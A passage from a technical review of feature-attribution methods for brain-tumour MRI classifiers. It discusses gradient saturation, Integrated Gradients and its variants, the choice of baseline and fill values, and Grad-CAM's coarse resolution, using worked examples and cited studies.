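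Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, hoped to settle the choice of method by listing properties that any attribution method should have. They argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. But they concede that methods averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can meet the same requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of requirements that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. Such proofs establish which method meets a given set of requirements, but a radiologist still has to decide which requirements matter. Someone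 who wonders whether the network would still report a glioma if the rim had not taken up contrast needs a measure like occlusion, while someone worried about a slight change in scanner brightness needs the gradient.

### Saturation inside the network

In the original example, the signals add up to 1.5 but the output is capped at 1, so the output doesn't change unless the signals fall by more than 0.5. This effect is called saturation. The gradient of (0, 0) correctly shows that small changes have no effect, but it doesn't mean that the network ignored the tumour.

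Saturation can also change which region looks most important. Suppose the network also responds weakly to the brightness of the scalp, $c$, so that the score is $\min(1,a+b)+0.1c$, with $c=1$. The gradient is now (0, 0, 0.1), so the scalp has the highest value in the heatmap. Integrated Gradients gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.1), which ranks the scalp last. Most software rescales a heatmap so that its highest value is bright red, which would hide how small the gradient's 0.1 is. Sundararajan and colleagues say saturation is why gradients can focus on irrelevant features in photographs.

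An output ceiling can affect perturbation methods too. In the version of Shrikumar and colleagues, with both signals at 1, either region alone is enough to reach the ceiling. Removing one region therefore doesn't change the output, so occlusion also gives (0, 0). Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (0.5, 0.5).

Blake and colleagues studied a brain tumour network that still reported a tumour in 77% of the partly masked images that RISE produced. For some scans, SHAP gave a heatmap that was zero everywhere, because none of its altered images changed the classification. Taken at face value, such a heatmap would mean that no part of the scan contributed to the network's detection of a tumour.

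### Saturation of the final probability

The conversion from scores to probabilities is another place where slopes flatten, since no probability can exceed 1. With two classes, the probability $p$ of the first class depends only on the difference $d$ between the two scores, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.0025 when $p=0.9975$, so a very confident network has a gradient map about a hundred times fainter than an undecided one with the same score slopes. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so it cancels when the software divides each map by its highest value, and the gradient maps of the probability and of $d$ then look identical. Saturation inside the network, however, can change the order of the pixels and make the scalp rank above the tumour.

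This holds for the gradient and for gradient times input, but not for Integrated Gradients, where the factor changes with the probability along the path. Explaining the probability gives most weight to the stretch where the probability is far from both 0 and 1. If the rim matters more on that stretch and the swelling matters more elsewhere, the map of the probability will give relatively more weight to the rim, even after rescaling.

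Several classes complicate matters further. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, write out the slope of a softmax probability, and their formula can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}=p_t\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where $t$ is the class to be explained, $k$ runs over its rivals, and $z$ and $p$ are the scores and probabilities. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 83% for glioma and 11% for meningioma, meningioma has about two thirds of what glioma leaves over, so the map mostly shows what separates those two classes. The map of the glioma score involves no such comparison. No common factor therefore links the two maps, and rescaling will not make them match.

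Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score rather than the probability. In their example, a network adds two inputs to get a score and converts it into a probability, with zero as the reference for both inputs. When the inputs are 50 and 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the probability. When both are 100, the first adds twice as much to the score, but its contribution to the probability drops to 0.25, because the probability was already near 1 and the two inputs now share the same rise. For networks with several classes, they take each part's contribution to a class and subtract its average contribution to all classes. This removes regions that raise every score equally, but the average gives implausible classes the same weight as likely ones.

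### Remedies and their limits

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, uses differences from the reference instead of slopes. It runs the network on both images, compares how much each unit's input and output changed, and passes credit backwards according to the ratio. In the worked example, the sum of the signals rises from 0 to 1.5 and the score from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 2/3. Multiplying each signal's change by this ratio gives the rim 2/3 and the swelling 1/3. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, but DeepLIFT doesn't have to compute a path.

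A drawback of DeepLIFT is that its result depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks that give the same output for every possible input can have different DeepLIFT attributions if their internal steps differ. DeepLIFT also has more than one rule for passing credit back. For the network that needs both signs, the basic rule gives all the credit to the weaker signal, while a refined rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, splits the credit evenly. Choosing between these rules therefore involves the same choice as choosing between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

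Integrated Gradients deals with saturation in the worked example because the flat stretch of the path adds nothing to the heatmap. In a real network, a flat stretch can still add to the heatmap, because the score also stays flat when large contributions from different pixels cancel out. If a small step along the path makes one pixel add 3 and another subtract 3, the score doesn't change, but both contributions enter the heatmap.

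The method is meant to avoid saturation, but Miglani and colleagues found that most of its heatmap came from the saturated part of the path. They tested three networks on 2,500 ordinary photographs and cut the path where the score had completed 90% of its rise, which was on average 28% to 49% of the way along, depending on the network. The saturated part after the cut accounted for only a tenth of the rise, yet its attributions were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep part before it. The full heatmap also looked more like the heatmap from the saturated part (a similarity of 0.85 to 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) than the one from the steep part (0.63 to 0.80).

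Using only the steep part of the path ranked the pixels better. Miglani and colleagues tested this by deleting pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the network's output. A larger gap means a better ranking. For one network, the gap was 0.28 with the steep part and 0.25 with the whole path, and the other two networks also improved. However, the credits then add up to only 90% of the rise. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the general formula for weighting parts of the path unequally. With such weighting, the credits add up to a weighted sum of the score's changes. Miglani and colleagues advise anyone using Integrated Gradients to plot the score and the slopes along the path, which would also show how far the problem affects a particular brain tumour network.

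*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) changes the route instead. The paper traces much of the noise to places on the straight path where irrelevant pixels have large slopes. Its method moves only some of the pixels at each step, typically the 10% with the smallest slopes among those that have not yet reached their final value, and the credits still add up to the full rise.

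In the worked example, a tiny difference between slopes can decide how Guided Integrated Gradients divides the credit. If the network responds one per cent less to the swelling than to the rim, the guided path brings in all of the swelling first, and the credits are about (0.5, 0.5). If it responds one per cent less to the rim, the rim comes first and the credits are about (1, 0). The Shapley value averages these two orders, whereas Guided Integrated Gradients uses only one. Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version with anchors, points where the guided path must rejoin the straight one. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

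On medical images, the guided version needed anchors to outperform ordinary Integrated Gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested a network that detects diabetic eye disease on 165 photographs of the retina. They measured each heatmap's plausibility by how well it ranked pixels that human annotators had marked above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.833. The guided version scored 0.863 with 20 anchors but only 0.619 without them, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. On everyday photographs, the version without anchors had produced more plausible heatmaps than ordinary Integrated Gradients.

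New variants keep appearing. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the score changes. *IG2* (2024) uses the network's gradients to build both the path and the baseline, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the image's dominant structures before its details. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant that splits each small rise in the score in proportion to the squared slopes, so flat stretches add nothing, however large the individual slopes are. In the worked example, both slopes are 1 while the score rises, so this rule would give (0.5, 0.5), another answer for the same network and scan.

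### Do the remedies help in practice?

Results from recent tests are mixed, and little of the evidence comes from brain tumours. Asare tested Integrated Gradients but not the plain gradient or any of the repaired versions, so we cannot tell from the energy ratios whether integrating along a path helped.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares explanation methods on microscope slides of two types of lung cancer, using two classifiers. A method scores higher when its heatmaps better match the regions relevant to the decision. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient scored within 0.004 of each other in all four combinations of cancer type and classifier, and for one cancer type neither scored much higher than random attributions. Integrated Decision Gradients scored 0.03 to 0.16 higher than both in three combinations and about 0.03 lower in the fourth. Scores varied a lot between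 slides, so only the larger gaps mean much.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a broader comparison, in which the plain gradient scored 0.56 on the pointing game, Integrated Gradients about 0.63, DeepLIFT 0.73 and SmoothGrad 0.79. Integrated Gradients was barely better than the gradient at ranking pixels for deletion, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. SmoothGrad, which uses no reference image, did better than both.

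The closest evidence from brain MRI comes from *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, whose networks predict cognitive test scores from measurements of brain regions. In those networks, gradient times input correlated with Integrated Gradients at 0.96 or more. Heavy saturation should make the two methods disagree, as in the worked example, where Integrated Gradients gives (0.67, 0.33) and gradient times input gives (0, 0). Their close match suggests that saturation had little effect on those networks. Shrikumar and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a network for handwritten digits, on which the two methods performed about equally well. Researchers therefore need to check for saturation in each network, because a tumour classifier whose predicted probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1 may well behave differently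 from a network that predicts test scores.

### One account of seven methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many attribution methods do the same thing in different places. Each one fits a simple function to the network over a set of altered versions of the input, which they call a neighbourhood:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\big]$$

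Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is a candidate simple function, which multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results. The symbol $\xi$ is a random alteration of the scan $x$, $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ for that alteration, and $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}$ averages over all alterations. The best-fitting function is $g^*$, and its weights are the heatmap. The methods differ in the alterations they use and in what the simple function has to match.

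| Method | Altered versions of the scan | What the simple function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A vanishingly small amount of noise added | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | A larger amount of noise added | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The whole scan dimmed very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole scan dimmed by any amount, down to zero | Slopes |
| LIME | Random combinations of parts blanked, favouring versions close to the scan | Output |
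| KernelSHAP | Random combinations of parts blanked, with weights from game theory | Output |
| Occlusion | One part blanked at a time | Drop in output |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, using weights that force the simple function to be exact when both regions are absent and when both are present. In the worked example, the two credits must therefore add up to 1. Within that constraint, the function should come as close as possible to a score of 1 for the rim alone and 0.5 for the swelling alone. The closest fit gives the rim 0.75 and the swelling 0.25, which are the Shapley values, and misses each target by 0.25. The gradient's simple function is exact for tiny changes but off by 1 when both regions are removed. Occlusion's is exact when either region is removed alone, but it gives a loss of 0.5 when both are removed, half the true loss of 1.

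No pair of credits matches every score. When credits are added to a starting score of zero, 5/6 for the rim and 1/3 for the swelling make the largest error as small as possible, but they still miss the scores for the rim alone, the swelling alone and both together by 1/6 each. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a simple function fits the network over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any simple function can achieve overall. If the network is itself as simple as the function, that minimum is zero.

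In that simple case, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the network's weights, while the other methods in the table return the weights multiplied by the input. For the faint rim, the first group therefore gives (1, 1) and the second gives (0.4, 0.5). Han and colleagues use recovery of the weights as a guide for choosing a method, so for continuous data they favour methods such as the gradient and SmoothGrad. This guide is less helpful for a saturated network, where the gradient gives (0, 0) even though it passes the test for simple networks.

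Their experiments used tables of data, not images. They took a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, altered the inputs that each method ranked as least important, and checked how little the prediction changed. When they replaced the inputs with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the ranking of methods in breast MRI also changed with the way the test replaced image regions.

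A heatmap also doesn't show how good the fit was. The gradient would be (0, 0) both for the worked example and for a network that outputs 1 for every scan. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation of this kind reveals nothing definite about a network unless we know that the network is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs.

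### Is the conflict an artefact of the tools?

Blake and colleagues concluded that the conflict between their tools can only be an artefact of the tools. If an artefact means an error, the worked example contradicts this, because occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree there without any error.

The conflict comes partly from the network, so the claim is also wrong if it means that only the tools are responsible. When the rim was fainter, the same three methods agreed exactly, because the network then simply added up its evidence. With the same reference and the same division into parts, they disagree only when the network combines its evidence in a more complicated way, such as accepting one sign in place of another. Blake and colleagues' network probably did this, since it still classified many masked images as tumours.

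This doesn't rule out faults in the tools. Han and colleagues' account doesn't cover three of the five, because it excludes Grad-CAM and doesn't discuss RISE or ReX. Blake and colleagues also found real faults, such as heat at the front of the head that came from the particular random masks RISE had drawn. Their tools also hid regions in different ways. LIME filled them with an average brightness, while SHAP blurred them.

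Checking each method separately helps distinguish calculation errors from differences in definition. The credits from Integrated Gradients should add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's score, and if they don't, the calculation needs more steps. Shapley estimates should stabilise as the number of samples grows. If both methods pass these checks and their heatmaps still disagree about the rim, more computation will not reconcile them.

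## What difference does the baseline or fill value make?

Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion all compare a region with a baseline image or with a fill value that replaces the hidden part, so changing the baseline or fill value can change the heatmap. The worked examples so far set a missing region to zero and took zero to mean "nothing there", but no value in a real scan means that. According to *GANMEX*, a 2021 paper on generating baselines, researchers usually treat the choice of baseline as an afterthought, and most methods use one uniform value by default.

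No brain scan is a neutral baseline. Even a healthy brain is evidence for "no tumour", and a black image contains no brain. A softmax classifier also can't abstain, because its class probabilities must sum to 100% for any input, even a black image.

### A bright rim and a dark core

Suppose the bright rim of a glioblastoma has an intensity of 0.9 on contrast-enhanced T1 and the dark necrotic core has an intensity of 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A simple network computes its glioma score by adding the rim's intensity (weight +1) and subtracting the core's (weight −1), so the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

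As with the fainter rim earlier, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion all give the same credit here:

$$\text{credit}_i=w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the region's weight, $x_i$ its intensity in the scan and $x'_i$ its intensity in the baseline. Any disagreement must therefore come from the baseline.

A black baseline gives the rim an attribution of 0.9 and the core −0.1. A mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives the rim 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the core −(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The core counted slightly against glioma with the black baseline but now counts as strongly for it as the rim does, although the network and the scan are the same. A white baseline swaps the original values, giving the rim −0.1 and the core 0.9.

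All three results are correct. The core is slightly brighter than black, which lowers the score, but darker than grey, which raises it. A radiologist who regards dead tissue as a sign of glioblastoma may find the grey comparison more natural, but it describes the network no more accurately than the black one.

The display can hide the change of sign. Asare took the absolute values of the Integrated Gradients credits, as many researchers do. With that convention, the core's credit would go from 0.1 to 0.4, and the heatmaps would not show that the core had switched from evidence against glioma to evidence for it.

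In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral baseline should lie on the network's decision boundary, where the output favours no class. They also warn that with a baseline far from the data, the credits mostly reflect the distance to it and look similar for both classes. However, many images can lie on the boundary. In the rim-and-core example, every uniform image scores exactly 0, whether it is black, grey or white. Morasso and colleagues therefore add a rule for choosing among images on the boundary, but they tested their method only on synthetic data.

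### When zero is not black

Researchers usually rescale a scan's intensities before it enters the network. A common recipe subtracts the mean intensity $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After this step, an array of zeros represents an image in which every pixel has the average intensity, so anyone who uses zeros as a "black" baseline is actually using a grey one.

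For MedSigLIP-448, Asare normalised the images with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so black becomes −1, white becomes 1, and zero is the mid-grey of the example above. For the other five networks, Asare used the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, which puts black at about −2. Asare describes the Integrated Gradients baseline as black, so the correct value would be −1 for MedSigLIP-448 and about −2 for the other networks.

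The mistake matters most for the dark air around the head. On MedSigLIP's scale, the rim becomes 0.8, the core −0.8 and the air −1, so the air is further from zero than the tumour. Because the new scale is twice as long, the weights of the rim and core halve to 0.5 and −0.5. With a baseline of zeros, the rim and core each get a credit of 0.4, as they did with mid-grey.

Suppose that air fills half of a 224 by 224 pixel image, or 25,088 pixels, and that the network has a weight of −0.00004 for each of them. Every air pixel gets a credit of 0.00004, which is too faint to notice. Together they get 1.0, more than the 0.8 of the whole tumour, so only 44% of the heat is inside the tumour. With a true black baseline of −1, the air gets no credit and all the heat is inside the tumour. Such small weights are plausible because air looks nearly the same in every scan, so training does little to remove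 them.

Some researchers normalise only the brain and leave the background at zero. A baseline of zeros then matches both the background air and brain tissue of average brightness. As a result, the air receives no attribution, and neither does any tumour tissue of average brightness.

In *ICAM-reg*, a paper on Alzheimer's disease, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) scaled each brain scan from −1 to 1 and used zero both as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and as the fill value for occlusion. Zero was therefore halfway between each scan's darkest and brightest points, so it represented a different brightness in each patient. Bass and colleagues scored the heatmaps only within brain tissue, so heat in the background could not affect the result. Inside the brain, however, tissue close to mid-grey would get almost no credit.

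In their test, the correlation with a map of the actual disease changes was about 0.4 for Integrated Gradients and 0.36 for occlusion. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that needs no baseline, reached about 0.54. The grey baseline may explain part of this gap, but we can't tell how much without a run that uses a black baseline.

### What each common baseline hides or adds

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the weakness of a zero baseline with a network that predicts a patient's risk from medical data, including blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero, the explanation attributes none of the high risk to blood sugar because the patient's value equals the baseline.

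A black baseline can understate the importance of a dark necrotic core. If the core were completely black, it would get no credit, however much the network relied on its darkness. Any uniform baseline has this effect on tissue that matches its brightness. A white baseline affects the brightest tissue, and an average grey one affects tissue of average brightness, which makes up much of a brain.

A single fill value gives no credit to tissue that already has that brightness. Using a blurred copy of the scan instead avoids this problem, but it favours edges and fine detail. Blurring changes almost nothing in the middle of a large, even patch of swelling, so the middle gets almost no credit. The border gets more because blurring mixes bright and dark tissue there. The heatmap might therefore outline the swelling even if the network responds to all of it equally.

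A random-noise baseline adds speckle because neighbouring pixels with the same intensity and weight can get different credit. If each baseline pixel is a random value between 0 and 1, a rim pixel with intensity 0.9 and weight 1 can get any credit from −0.1 to 0.9. Averaging the credits over many noise baselines removes the speckle. In the rim-and-core network, the average credits are (0.4, 0.4), the same as with a mid-grey baseline.

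Expected gradients averages over real scans instead. It draws baselines from a collection $D$, usually the training data, and takes the mean of the Integrated Gradients credits:

$$\text{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x,x')\big]$$

Expected gradients uses many scans as baselines, so no single brightness is always ignored, but the result depends on which scans are in the collection. The Figshare set has no tumour-free scans, so the method would compare a glioma only with other tumours. Signs that all tumours share would tend to cancel out, and the heatmap would mainly show what distinguishes this glioma from the others. That is useful for understanding why the network chose glioma over meningioma, but misleading for understanding how it detected a tumour at all.

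*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* raises a similar concern that, for microscope slides, a baseline averaged over the dataset leans towards the most common class. It instead compares slides that contain a tumour with samples from slides that do not.

Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than a single-baseline method before the credits add up to the right total. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. In brain scans, this could happen because other people's skulls and brain folds lie in slightly different places from the patient's, so the comparison includes differences in anatomy as well as the tumour.

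### How much the choice matters on brain MRI

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurements of the baseline's effect in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They explained one brain MRI classifier with Integrated Gradients and changed only the baseline. They scaled the scans from 0 to 1, so a baseline of zero was black. The table shows how much of the attribution fell inside the tumour mask, with standard errors of about one percentage point or less.

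| Baseline | Heat inside the tumour mask |
|---|---|
| Black | 35% |
| White | 16% |
| Blurred copy of the scan | 19% |
| Random noise | 18% |
| 50 random training scans (expected gradients) | 25% |
| Average of all healthy training scans | 17% |
| 50 random healthy training scans | 26% |
| Healthy version of the same brain, from a diffusion model | 40% |
| Healthy version of the same brain, from an autoencoder | 39% |

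Switching the baseline from black to white more than halved the share of heat inside the tumour. Someone comparing two methods with different baselines could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the methods. Changing the path had no such effect. Guided Integrated Gradients, which uses a different path, also put 35% of its heat in the tumour.

A black baseline probably does well here because the air around the head is also black and so receives no attribution. This advantage doesn't carry over to other images. On chest X-rays, Geiger and colleagues found that 8% of the heat fell inside the mask with a black baseline, compared with 10% with white and 13% with a blurred copy. Sturmfels and colleagues also did not identify a best baseline for ordinary photographs.

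Like all mask scores, these percentages measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### A healthy version of the same brain

Heatmaps showed the most heat in the tumour when the baseline was an artificial scan of the same brain without the disease. Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for such a baseline: it should produce a near-neutral network output for the disease, be a plausible scan, and stay close to the patient's own scan. In the rim-and-core example, if healthy tissue has an intensity of 0.4, replacing both regions with it gives the rim a credit of 0.5 and the core a credit of 0.3. These credits show how much each region's departure from healthy tissue raised the score.

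Geiger and colleagues generated the healthy versions in two ways. The first used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They adjusted the code until the classifier's output moved towards healthy. The second used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images. They added noise to the scan and then removed it while steering towards a healthy result, without using the classifier.

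It matters more that the baseline shows the same patient's brain than that it shows a healthy one. Healthy scans of other people did barely better as baselines than random training scans (26% compared with 25%). The average of all healthy scans did much worse, perhaps because averaging blurs away individual anatomy.

One objection to using a generated baseline is that Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the scan and the baseline. A region that is identical in both therefore gets no attribution, however the network uses it. If the generator changes only the tumour, all the attribution falls on the tumour.

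Geiger and colleagues present this as a guarantee. They define a perfect healthy baseline, $x^*$, as one that differs from the scan only in the parts responsible for the prediction, and take its heatmap as the ideal. They then prove that another baseline $b$ can't lead too far from that ideal:

$$\lVert \text{IG}(x,b)-\text{IG}(x,x^*)\rVert\le C\,\lVert b-x^*\rVert$$

The constant $C$ depends on how steep and how curved the network's output is. The formula bounds the worst-case error, so a closer baseline lowers the maximum error but not necessarily the actual error. The ideal also assumes that the network responds to what the generator removed.

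The study illustrated the proof by placing tumour-shaped objects in half of a set of healthy scans and training a classifier to detect them. Each altered scan therefore had an exact healthy version, the original. As the baseline moved from the original scan, through the generated versions, to black, the heatmaps matched the objects less and less well. However, the good match at the start was guaranteed, because the original and altered scans differed only at the object and no heat could fall anywhere else.

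This arithmetic can hide a shortcut. In the earlier example of the scanner's bright band, suppose the tumour adds 0.3 to the score and the band adds 0.7. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would give the band 0.7. If the generator removes the tumour but keeps the band, the method gives the tumour 0.3 and the band nothing. The software then rescales the colours, so the tumour appears bright red and the heatmap looks perfect.

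The network still gives the healthy version a score of 0.7 out of 1, so removing the tumour accounts for less than a third of the original score. This baseline therefore fails Geiger and colleagues' first condition, that the output be close to neutral. Anyone who uses a generated baseline should check that it changes the network's output substantially.

Generated images sometimes fail when a separate classifier checks them. Bass and colleagues used two generators, their own and an earlier one, to make brain scans of older people look younger. A separate classifier labelled 82% of the images from their own generator as young, but only 12% of those from the earlier one. It labelled 94% of real scans of younger people as young.

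Using the classifier to guide the generator makes the classifier's output more likely to change, but the generator may then alter anything that affects that output, including patterns with no medical meaning. A generator that doesn't use the classifier avoids this circularity, but it can leave in place a shortcut the classifier relies on, unless the shortcut also distinguishes the healthy scans the generator learned from. Geiger and colleagues report that their generators mostly changed clinically relevant regions.

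The heatmaps also depended on the network, not just on what the generator had changed. When Geiger and colleagues subtracted the healthy version from the scan, only about 10% of the difference lay inside the tumour mask, because the generators had made small changes all over the image. With Integrated Gradients, which weights each change by the network's response to it, the share inside the mask rose to about 40%.

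### Patches, averages and blurs

Perturbation methods also require a fill value each time they hide part of a scan. A black patch over the rim removes its brightness, but over healthy tissue it can look like a necrotic core. Suppose the core region in the simple network contained healthy tissue with an intensity of 0.4. Covering it with black would raise the glioma score by 0.4, so occlusion would mark the healthy tissue as evidence against glioma.

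The edges of a patch can matter too. Real scans don't contain black squares with sharp sides, so a network doesn't learn to handle them in training. Blake and colleagues found that their heatmaps sometimes highlighted the eyes, and they suspect this happened because eyes and tumours both have sharp edges. If so, the outline of a patch could itself raise the tumour score. RISE softens the edges of its masks, which reduces this risk but leaves some pixels only partly hidden.

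The effect of a fill value is hard to separate from the effect of removing what it replaced. When Asare set everything outside the brain to zero, the accuracy of nine trained networks fell by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for eight of them. The networks may have lost useful cues in the background, or they may have reacted to the altered images.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. As Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the blended images along its path don't come from the training data either. A scanner wouldn't normally produce a scan at 30% of its usual brightness, for example. Using a healthy version of the same brain as the baseline should keep the path closer to realistic scans, which is one argument for using it.

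A milder fill can fail in the opposite way, by changing the image too little. By default, LIME fills each superpixel with its own average brightness, which is often close to the original because the pixels within it are similar. In the rim-and-core example, an even rim of 0.9 stays at 0.9 and an even core of 0.1 stays at 0.1, so the score never changes and LIME gives both regions zero importance.

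Blake and colleagues found that the altered images LIME produced from real scans varied little. They attribute this to MRI slices being much more uniform than the photographs LIME was designed for. A low LIME value may therefore mean that the network did not use a region, or that the fill hardly altered it.

The effect of SHAP's blur also depends on the size of the tumour. Blake and colleagues used a blur window of 64 by 64 pixels on slices of 256 by 256. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with the average of the window around it, and a tumour of intensity 0.9 lies in tissue of intensity 0.4. If the tumour is 20 pixels wide, it fills about a tenth of the window, and its centre drops to 0.45, so the blur nearly erases it. If the tumour is wider than the window, its centre stays at 0.9 and much of the tumour remains visible.

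In a small trial, Blake and colleagues found no single window size that worked best. Different sizes gave different heatmaps, and some were empty. The network's readiness to report a tumour could explain the empty ones, but so could a blur that left enough of the tumour visible.

The different fills also make the five tools harder to compare, because the gap between LIME's and SHAP's scores can't be attributed only to their rules for dividing credit. Asare's study similarly uses a black baseline for Integrated Gradients but 50 training images for a version of SHAP.

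For future work, Blake and colleagues suggest filling hidden areas with healthy-looking tissue from an autoencoder, since neither zero nor an average is clinically meaningful. Other researchers had already done this with recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A healthy fill could avoid both the black square and the ineffective average, but the heatmap would then depend on how well the autoencoder had learned what healthy tissue looks like.

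### Reporting and testing the choice

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers report the baseline and the number of integration steps. For MRI, readers need the baseline's value on the original intensity scale and the normalisation that followed, because "black" or "zero" isn't precise enough. For expected gradients, they also need the number of reference scans and their classes. For perturbation methods, they need the fill value, the size of the patch or blur window, and whether the edges were sharp or soft.

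The network's output for the baseline is just as important. If the probability of glioma is 95% for the scan and 60% for the baseline, the credits from Integrated Gradients add up to 35 percentage points, and the heatmap doesn't explain the other 60.

To test how sensitive a heatmap is, a researcher can repeat the calculation with several baselines. In the rim-and-core example, a uniform baseline of brightness $c$ gives

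$$\text{rim}=0.9-c,\qquad \text{core}=c-0.1$$

The rim therefore ranks first with any baseline darker than 0.5, and the core ranks first with any brighter one. For a real network, the researcher could produce heatmaps using black, average tissue and a healthy version of the same brain as baselines, then compare them by rank correlation over the brain pixels only and by how much their hottest regions overlap. The comparison should include the sign of each region's credit, because a region can keep its rank while changing from evidence for a tumour to evidence against it.

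If the tumour rim ranks near the top with every baseline, its importance doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. If it is prominent only with a black baseline, the caption should state that the heatmap shows contributions compared with black. A comparison of Integrated Gradients with SHAP should use the same baseline for both, so that any remaining difference comes from the methods.

A simple control for occlusion is to cover the tumour with a patch, then cover healthy tissue in the mirror position on the other side of the brain with an identical patch. If the first patch lowers the predicted probability of glioma by 30 percentage points and the second lowers it by 25, most of the first drop may be a reaction to the patch itself. The control isn't perfect because the network may also use the healthy side, so it is worth repeating with a different fill and on scans without a tumour.

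## How do coarse grids, pixel groups and random sampling change the map?

A heatmap colours every pixel of a scan, but many attribution methods calculate far fewer numbers than there are pixels. Grad-CAM may calculate only 49 and LIME about 40, and software spreads them over the whole image. LIME and RISE also estimate their numbers from random samples. So two methods can highlight different regions even if they explain the same output and use the same fill value.

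### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from one layer of a convolutional network. The layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which shows how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $y^c$ the score of class $c$, and $Z$ the number of cells in the grid.

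The method first computes the slope of the class score with respect to every value in the stack. It then averages the slopes over each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Next it adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

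Finally, the software enlarges this small grid to the size of the scan by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cells' values.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Late convolutional layers respond to meaningful parts of an object rather than simple edges, but the fully connected layers after them don't preserve position. Earlier layers usually have a finer grid, but their heatmaps distinguished less well between classes.

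They remove negative totals because those areas probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. On a brain scan, this step makes a region that lowers the glioma score look the same as one that has no effect.

Not all software called "Grad-CAM" follows this recipe. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that some versions use slopes of the probability instead of the score, and others discard negative slopes before averaging. Two studies that report Grad-CAM heatmaps may therefore have used different formulas.

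### A tumour smaller than one cell

Many convolutional networks reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid by their last layer, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. The average tumour in Asare's masked images covers 1.6% of the image, or about 800 pixels, which is less than the area of a single cell.

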